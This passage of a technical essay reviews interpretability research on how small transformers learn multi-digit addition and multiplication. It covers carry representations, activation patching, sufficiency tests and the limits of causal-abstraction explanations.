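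The contrast with the 100-digit results of McLeish and colleagues is stark but hard to interpret, because the models and training differed. For instance, if the labels did not start at random numbers in training, the labels for columns 21 to 24 would have been new to the model.

Alignment therefore explains many, but not all, failures at greater lengths. The difficulty also occurs outside transformers. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Mamba, a network of a different design, learned five-digit addition perfectly in both plain and reversed order but showed little or no ability to add longer numbers.

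### Separators in multiplication

A format can also help with the carry itself. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, from October 2026, trained small six-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, where the carry into a column can be as large as 30. The networks wrote the product directly, highest digit first. With the digits next to each other, the network got 1 percent of the products right. With a space token between digits, as in 0 1 2 3 * 0 4 5 6, three networks got 89, 80 and 78 percent right. Only one network was trained without spaces, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

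The network computes each answer digit at the space before it. In principal component plots, the vectors at this position formed a ring, and a vector's place on the ring corresponded to the incoming carry. The researchers then patched the vector from one problem into another that had a different carry but nearly always the same sum of digit products in that column. For the thousands digit, patching after the fifth of the six layers changed the answer to the one the new carry implied in 84 percent of cases. In some other columns, the carry first appeared at the space before the neighbouring digit and later moved to the column's own position.

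The patching doesn't show whether the position holds the carry alone or the total of the column sum and the carry, because the two problems had the same column sum. Patching between problems with different column sums would distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers attribute the effect of the spaces to the extra position each one gives the network, which it can use solely to compute the next digit. Without a space, the network has to use the same vector to represent the digit just written and to compute the next one. They mention extra room for computation and easier alignment as untested alternatives. Alignment seems the less likely of the two, because both formats pad the numbers to a fixed width, which keeps the distances between digits constant.

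Addition needs less help of this kind. The accurate adders of Quirke and colleagues have no separators and compute each answer digit at the position of the previous one, but their carry is only ever 0 or 1. Kruthoff's "=" signs give each digit an empty position. Index hints also provide an extra position, because the network computes each answer digit at the letter before it, so some of their benefit may come from that position and not from the label. Position coupling adds no tokens and still reached greater lengths than index hints in the same study, which suggests that the label matters more than the extra position for addition.

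## What would show that a network uses column addition

Studies of trained adders use different tests, but most of them support the same argument. It has five premises:

1. The network adds correctly.
2. Researchers can read column digits and carries from its activations, the values it computes as it runs.
3. Changing those values changes the answer as column addition predicts.
4. The parts that hold and use those values are enough to produce the answer.
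5. No rival method predicts the same results.

Anyone who accepted all five claims would find it hard to deny that the network uses column addition. But the evidence is stronger for some claims than for others, and it is weakest for the claim about rival explanations.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes the claims about reading and changing values precise. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which an algorithm abstracts a network if the network's internal states can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect in both. For example, column addition carries a 1 into the tens in 46 + 38 = 84. If a researcher changes that carry to 0 on paper and finishes the sum, she gets 74. She then runs the network on 46 + 38, but replaces the value of the part that supposedly holds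 the carry with its value from 51 + 12, where nothing carries. If column addition abstracts the network, the network should also answer 74. The share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

### Correct answers and readable carries

All correct methods give the same answers, so accuracy can only rule methods out. It rules out full column addition for Quirke and Barez's one-layer network. Many other networks fail on longer numbers, so they use at most a version of column addition limited to a fixed number of digits. Accuracy doesn't show which method the accurate two-layer adders use.

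A network's mistakes are more informative than its correct answers. The one-layer network's failure rate was informative, for example. But an accurate network makes hardly any mistakes, so researchers have to cause them by removing or replacing parts of the network.

Reading a carry from the activations does not by itself show that the network used the carry to add. If a vector contains a column's two digits and the answer digit the network is about to write, it also determines the incoming carry, whichever method produced the answer digit, because subtracting the two digits from the answer digit leaves the carry (mod 10). This objection applies to the probes of Quirke and colleagues, which find the resolved carry at the position where the network produces the answer digit.

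However, a linear probe can't do this subtraction reliably if the vector only holds separate codes for the three digits. It would have to add up one score for each digit, and over all pairs of digits the total has the same average with a carry as without one. A linear probe that succeeds on every kind of sum therefore shows that the network has already combined the digits in some way, but not that the network uses the result.

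Patching tests whether a network uses column addition, and Quirke and colleagues patched the resolved carry in four models. For Kruthoff's networks and the one-layer network, the only evidence that they use it comes from ablation.

### Keeping only the mapped parts

Researchers usually ablate part of a network to test whether the network needs it. They can also test whether the parts they have identified are sufficient to perform the task without the rest. Quirke and colleagues ran this sufficiency test on a five-digit adder by keeping 48 of its 152 nodes and overwriting the outputs of the other 104.

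| Nodes kept | What replaced the other outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 48 on the map | their averages over many sums | 0.94 |
| 48 on the map | their values from other sums (resampling) | 0.62 |
| 48 chosen at random | – | 0.00 |

The score of 0.94 shows that the map includes most of what the network needs for ordinary sums. Whether the score also shows that the map includes the parts that handle long cascades depends on the test sums. A network reduced to the two-column method would still get 98.65 percent of random five-digit sums right, so on random sums a score of 0.94 is compatible with getting every cascade through two or more 9s wrong. On sums with as many extra 9s as the training data, the two-column method would probably fail about 13 percent of the time, so 0.94 would be better evidence that the map includes those parts.

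Resampling is a harsher test than averaging because a value from another sum gives the remaining nodes false information, while an average gives them no information about any particular sum. The drop to 0.62 means that some of the 104 excluded nodes influence the answer.

The zero in the comparison with random sets is less impressive than it looks. If just ten nodes were indispensable, a random set of 48 would include all ten only about once in 200,000 tries, so almost any sensible map would beat random sets. A more demanding comparison would keep the indispensable nodes and choose only the rest at random.

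The test also gives more evidence about where the computation happens than about what it is. It doesn't examine what each node computes, so the same 48 nodes would get the same score even if every label on the map were wrong. The tested network also may not have been the one with the detailed 36-node map. A network with two layers and three heads per layer has eight nodes at each position, so the tested network's 152 nodes imply 19 positions, while the network with the detailed map has 18. The extra position is probably a plus sign in front of the answer.

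### How redundant heads escaped the map

The models that both add and subtract failed part of the sufficiency test. With only the mapped nodes left, a mixed model still selected the right operation and wrote the right sign every time, but it got certain digits of subtraction answers wrong.

Quirke and colleagues traced the gap to building the map by ablating one node at a time. Suppose three heads all deliver the same borrow. Removing any one of them leaves the answer correct, because the other two still deliver the borrow, so each head looks unnecessary and the map leaves out all three. The sufficiency test then removes everything that isn't on the map, including all three heads, and the model gets that digit wrong.

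Ablating every possible group would avoid this problem, but it is rarely practical, because even a network with 152 nodes has 573,800 sets of three. Quirke and colleagues instead used the failed digits to choose which nodes to restore. They took the last-layer heads at the positions where the network computes those digits and restored them as a group. Restoring about ten nodes raised subtraction accuracy to at least 0.94, while restoring random nodes made little difference until about 80 were back.

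The restored heads attend to the lower digits of the two numbers, and their combined output predicts the borrow perfectly. Patching also confirmed that these heads together control the answer digit. These checks make the finding much stronger than recovered accuracy alone would, because restoring parts until accuracy recovers will always produce some set that works.

These heads deliver the borrow in subtraction, not the carry in addition. Redundancy could also explain the adder's drop to 0.62, because unmapped heads that deliver a carry from the wrong sum would compete with the mapped ones. Each of these results comes from one random seed per model.

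### Steps that rival methods share

Quirke and Barez present their sub-tasks, such as the column digit and the own carry, as part of what any algorithm must do to add correctly. If they were right, finding these sub-tasks in a network would not be evidence for the school method over other methods, because a network that used carry lookahead or a place-value threshold would have them too. Anyone who knew that the network added accurately could already predict that it had them.

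The claim is too strong, because the hand-set transformer with 36 parameters adds ten-digit numbers without computing a column digit or a carry. The hypothesis that a network computes these sub-tasks could therefore be false. Finding them is evidence against methods that don't use them, but not against other methods that do.

A defender of the school method can reply that column addition is more than a list of parts. It has an order, from the units leftwards, and a dependence, because each column's carry comes from that column's total, including whatever arrived from the right. These features do separate it from some rivals:

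| Finding | Passing carries along | Lookahead | Place-value threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network adds the carry to a separate column digit | expected | expected | possible | ablations by Kruthoff |
| A column's code has three groups | not needed | expected | not expected | plots of several heads |
| Switching the deciding carry switches the answer digit | expected | expected | expected | patching in four models |
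| One column's incoming carry affects the next column's | expected | possible | not expected | ablation in one five-digit adder |

The order in which the networks process columns is mostly evidence against the school method. The plain-order adders classify their columns in a semi-random order, and Kruthoff's encoders produce all their answer digits at once. The automated search by Quirke and colleagues requires the network to classify every column before it writes the first answer digit, but meeting this requirement doesn't favour one method over another. The first digit can depend on every column, so any accurate plain-order adder has to gather information from all of them by then.

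The best evidence for dependence comes from the five-digit adder, where the hundreds and all higher digits rely on the head that helps compute the carry out of the tens. That head could supply the carry, but the ablation result would be explained equally well if it supplied a place-value total of the tens and units.

Patching could be more specific. In 2555 + 1448 = 4003, a carry starts in the units and passes through the tens and hundreds. A researcher could replace the signal for the carry into the hundreds with its value from 2555 + 1443 = 3998. The tens digits sum to 9 in both problems, but in the second no carry reaches the hundreds. Three wrong answers would then have different meanings:

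| Answer after the patch | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 3903 | The network uses the carry into the hundreds to find the carry into the thousands |
| 4903 | The network finds the carry into the thousands separately |
| 3993 | The signal describes the units column, and all higher columns draw on it |

The school method predicts 3903, although a lookahead method that reuses partial results would also give that answer. The researcher has to patch the network before it writes the thousands digit, because a later patch can't affect that digit.

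### How the hypothesis changed

Quirke and colleagues tried two other explanations of their five-digit adder before arriving at the three-valued carry. In one, the network looked up each pair of digits and stored their sum as one of 19 values, from 0 to 18. This code seemed compact enough to explain how the network could get the front digit right immediately after the "=" sign.

A place-value method needs the size of each digit sum, not just its three-valued carry, so the rejected account is closer to that method than the current one is. But the three clusters in the plots of individual heads fit the three-valued carry better.

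Quirke and colleagues fitted the current explanation to results from the five-digit adder, so the patches on six- and eight-digit models are a fairer test of it.

The claims also became more careful between versions of the paper. The February 2025 version covers 44 models and states that all fifteen two-layer adders implement the algorithm. Quirke and colleagues checked this by looking for the required sub-tasks in suitable positions, and patching had confirmed only "some aspects" of the calculation. In the latest version, which covers 46 models, they distinguish the four models they patched in depth from the others, where the claim rests on automated search and ablation. They also say they dropped some earlier accounts that failed their controls.

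Those failures make the surviving account more credible because they show that the tests can reject a plausible account. They don't show that it is better than an untested alternative. The experiments helped to choose between the account with 19 values and the account with three, but in both, the network combines results from separate columns. Neither replaces columns with a running total, as the 36-parameter design does.

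### Whether the carry came from the data

Quirke and colleagues present the algorithm as derived from the networks rather than imposed on them as a template. This is fair, at least for the details. For instance, nobody who started from the school method would have guessed that a network would classify the tens twice.

The researchers, however, had to define each sub-task before their program could search for it. Each definition specifies the digits the sub-task reads, the answer digit it affects, the difficulty of the sums that need it, and the expected results of plots and ablations. Although the program can fail to find a carry, it can't return a method that no one has defined. Quirke and Barez also say that their framework reflects an intuition that the network discovers small sub-tasks semi-independently and treats each digit semi-independently.

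The same ideas influenced the training data. Quirke and Barez's data generator added extra cascades, which their framework had identified as a difficult case, and Quirke and colleagues later altered digits so that more columns summed to 9. Quirke and Barez write that training and all loss calculations are completely independent of their framework, but this is true only of the loss, which is calculated from the answer digits alone.

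Adding extra cascades to the training data makes mistakes on them count more towards the training loss. This doesn't show the network how to carry, because any accurate method has to get those sums right. The extra cascades could still favour one method over another. The researchers deliberately added cascades but not other sums that are hard for a place-value method, such as 499 + 499, so the network gets extra practice at recognising 9s in particular.

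Kruthoff's networks kept column digits separate from carries without extra cascades in training, which suggests that the enrichment isn't the source of the carry. His sums allow only short cascades, so the question remains open for longer numbers. Researchers could train two sets of adders, one with extra 9s and one with extra totals of every kind near a power of ten, and check whether the three clusters appear in both.

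### Several perfect explanations for one network

Even a network that passes every test may have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR also gives the column digit in binary addition, where 1 + 1 leaves a 0 and carries a 1.

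Researchers used two methods to look for explanations of how a network computes XOR. They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms matched the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, in 159 different placements altogether.

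The example was typical of the trained networks. Fewer than 2 percent had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of the first kind. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five.

These numbers don't apply directly to adders. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Five-digit addition has ten billion inputs and six answer digits. When the small networks had to learn several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. An adder also has to get several digits right using shared parts, so it may be constrained in a similar way. But adders with about ten million parameters have far more room for alternative explanations.

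Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. That difference often doesn't affect whether the network uses column addition. For example, if any of three attention heads can supply a borrow, there is no single right answer about which head holds it, but the network still uses a borrow.

The description matters more when the network's variables differ from those in column addition. If the network selects between two answer digits it has already computed instead of adding a carry, calling the signal "the carry" describes its effect correctly but not the final step. To find out which step the network uses, a researcher would have to look for the unselected digit.

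Méloux and colleagues think that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, and they doubt that one extra node is a reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They suggest stricter tests that also require a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. The sufficiency test under resampling is one such test, and a score of 0.62 on it leaves a good deal unexplained. They also discuss requiring only that an explanation let us predict and control behaviour. The resolved carry does this well in the four patched models, whether or not the networks compute it by the school method.

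### When the translation does the carrying

A more basic problem is that if researchers allow translations of any complexity between a network and an algorithm, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Sutter and colleagues prove this under fairly mild conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sums are. Each layer must give every input its own vector and still be able to lead to any output. The algorithm's steps must also fit into the order of the layers.

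For example, suppose a network adds by place value but never computes a carry into the tens. If each sum has its own vector, a sufficiently complicated function can identify the sum from the vector, compute the carry and store it in a separate coordinate. When a researcher changes that coordinate, the function's inverse produces a vector from which the network happens to give the answer that column addition predicts, so the swap succeeds even though only the function computed the carry.

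Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this problem in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. With flexible translations, a simple algorithm for the task matched these models with 100 percent interchange-intervention accuracy. With linear translations, which can only rotate or reflect the vectors, the match in the largest model they tested was nearly perfect only after full training.

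The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. In another experiment, one of three algorithms stayed near 50 percent even with flexible translations, probably because the function wasn't powerful enough. Linear translations therefore make the test more informative, but they miss anything that a network stores in a more complicated form.

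The main patching results on adders avoid this problem because Quirke and colleagues swapped the outputs of whole components, so no trained translation could have supplied the carry. In one mixed model, they also found that the borrow has a simple linear form, lying along nearly the same direction in both kinds of subtraction (cosine about 0.9, where 1 means identical). The carry in addition lies along a very different direction, with a cosine of about 0.21.

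Linear probes separate sums with and without a carry less well at 10 to 13 digits. A more flexible translation of the network's activations might recover the carry there, but a high score alone would be weak evidence that the network carries, since the same method could also succeed on a network that doesn't.

To check a translation from the network's vectors to carries, a researcher could fit it only on sums where a carry passes through at most one 9, then test it on sums where a carry passes through three or more. A translation that only records which vectors go with which carries would be unlikely to succeed on these longer chains of carries. The researcher should also run the whole procedure on an untrained network, where it ought to fail.
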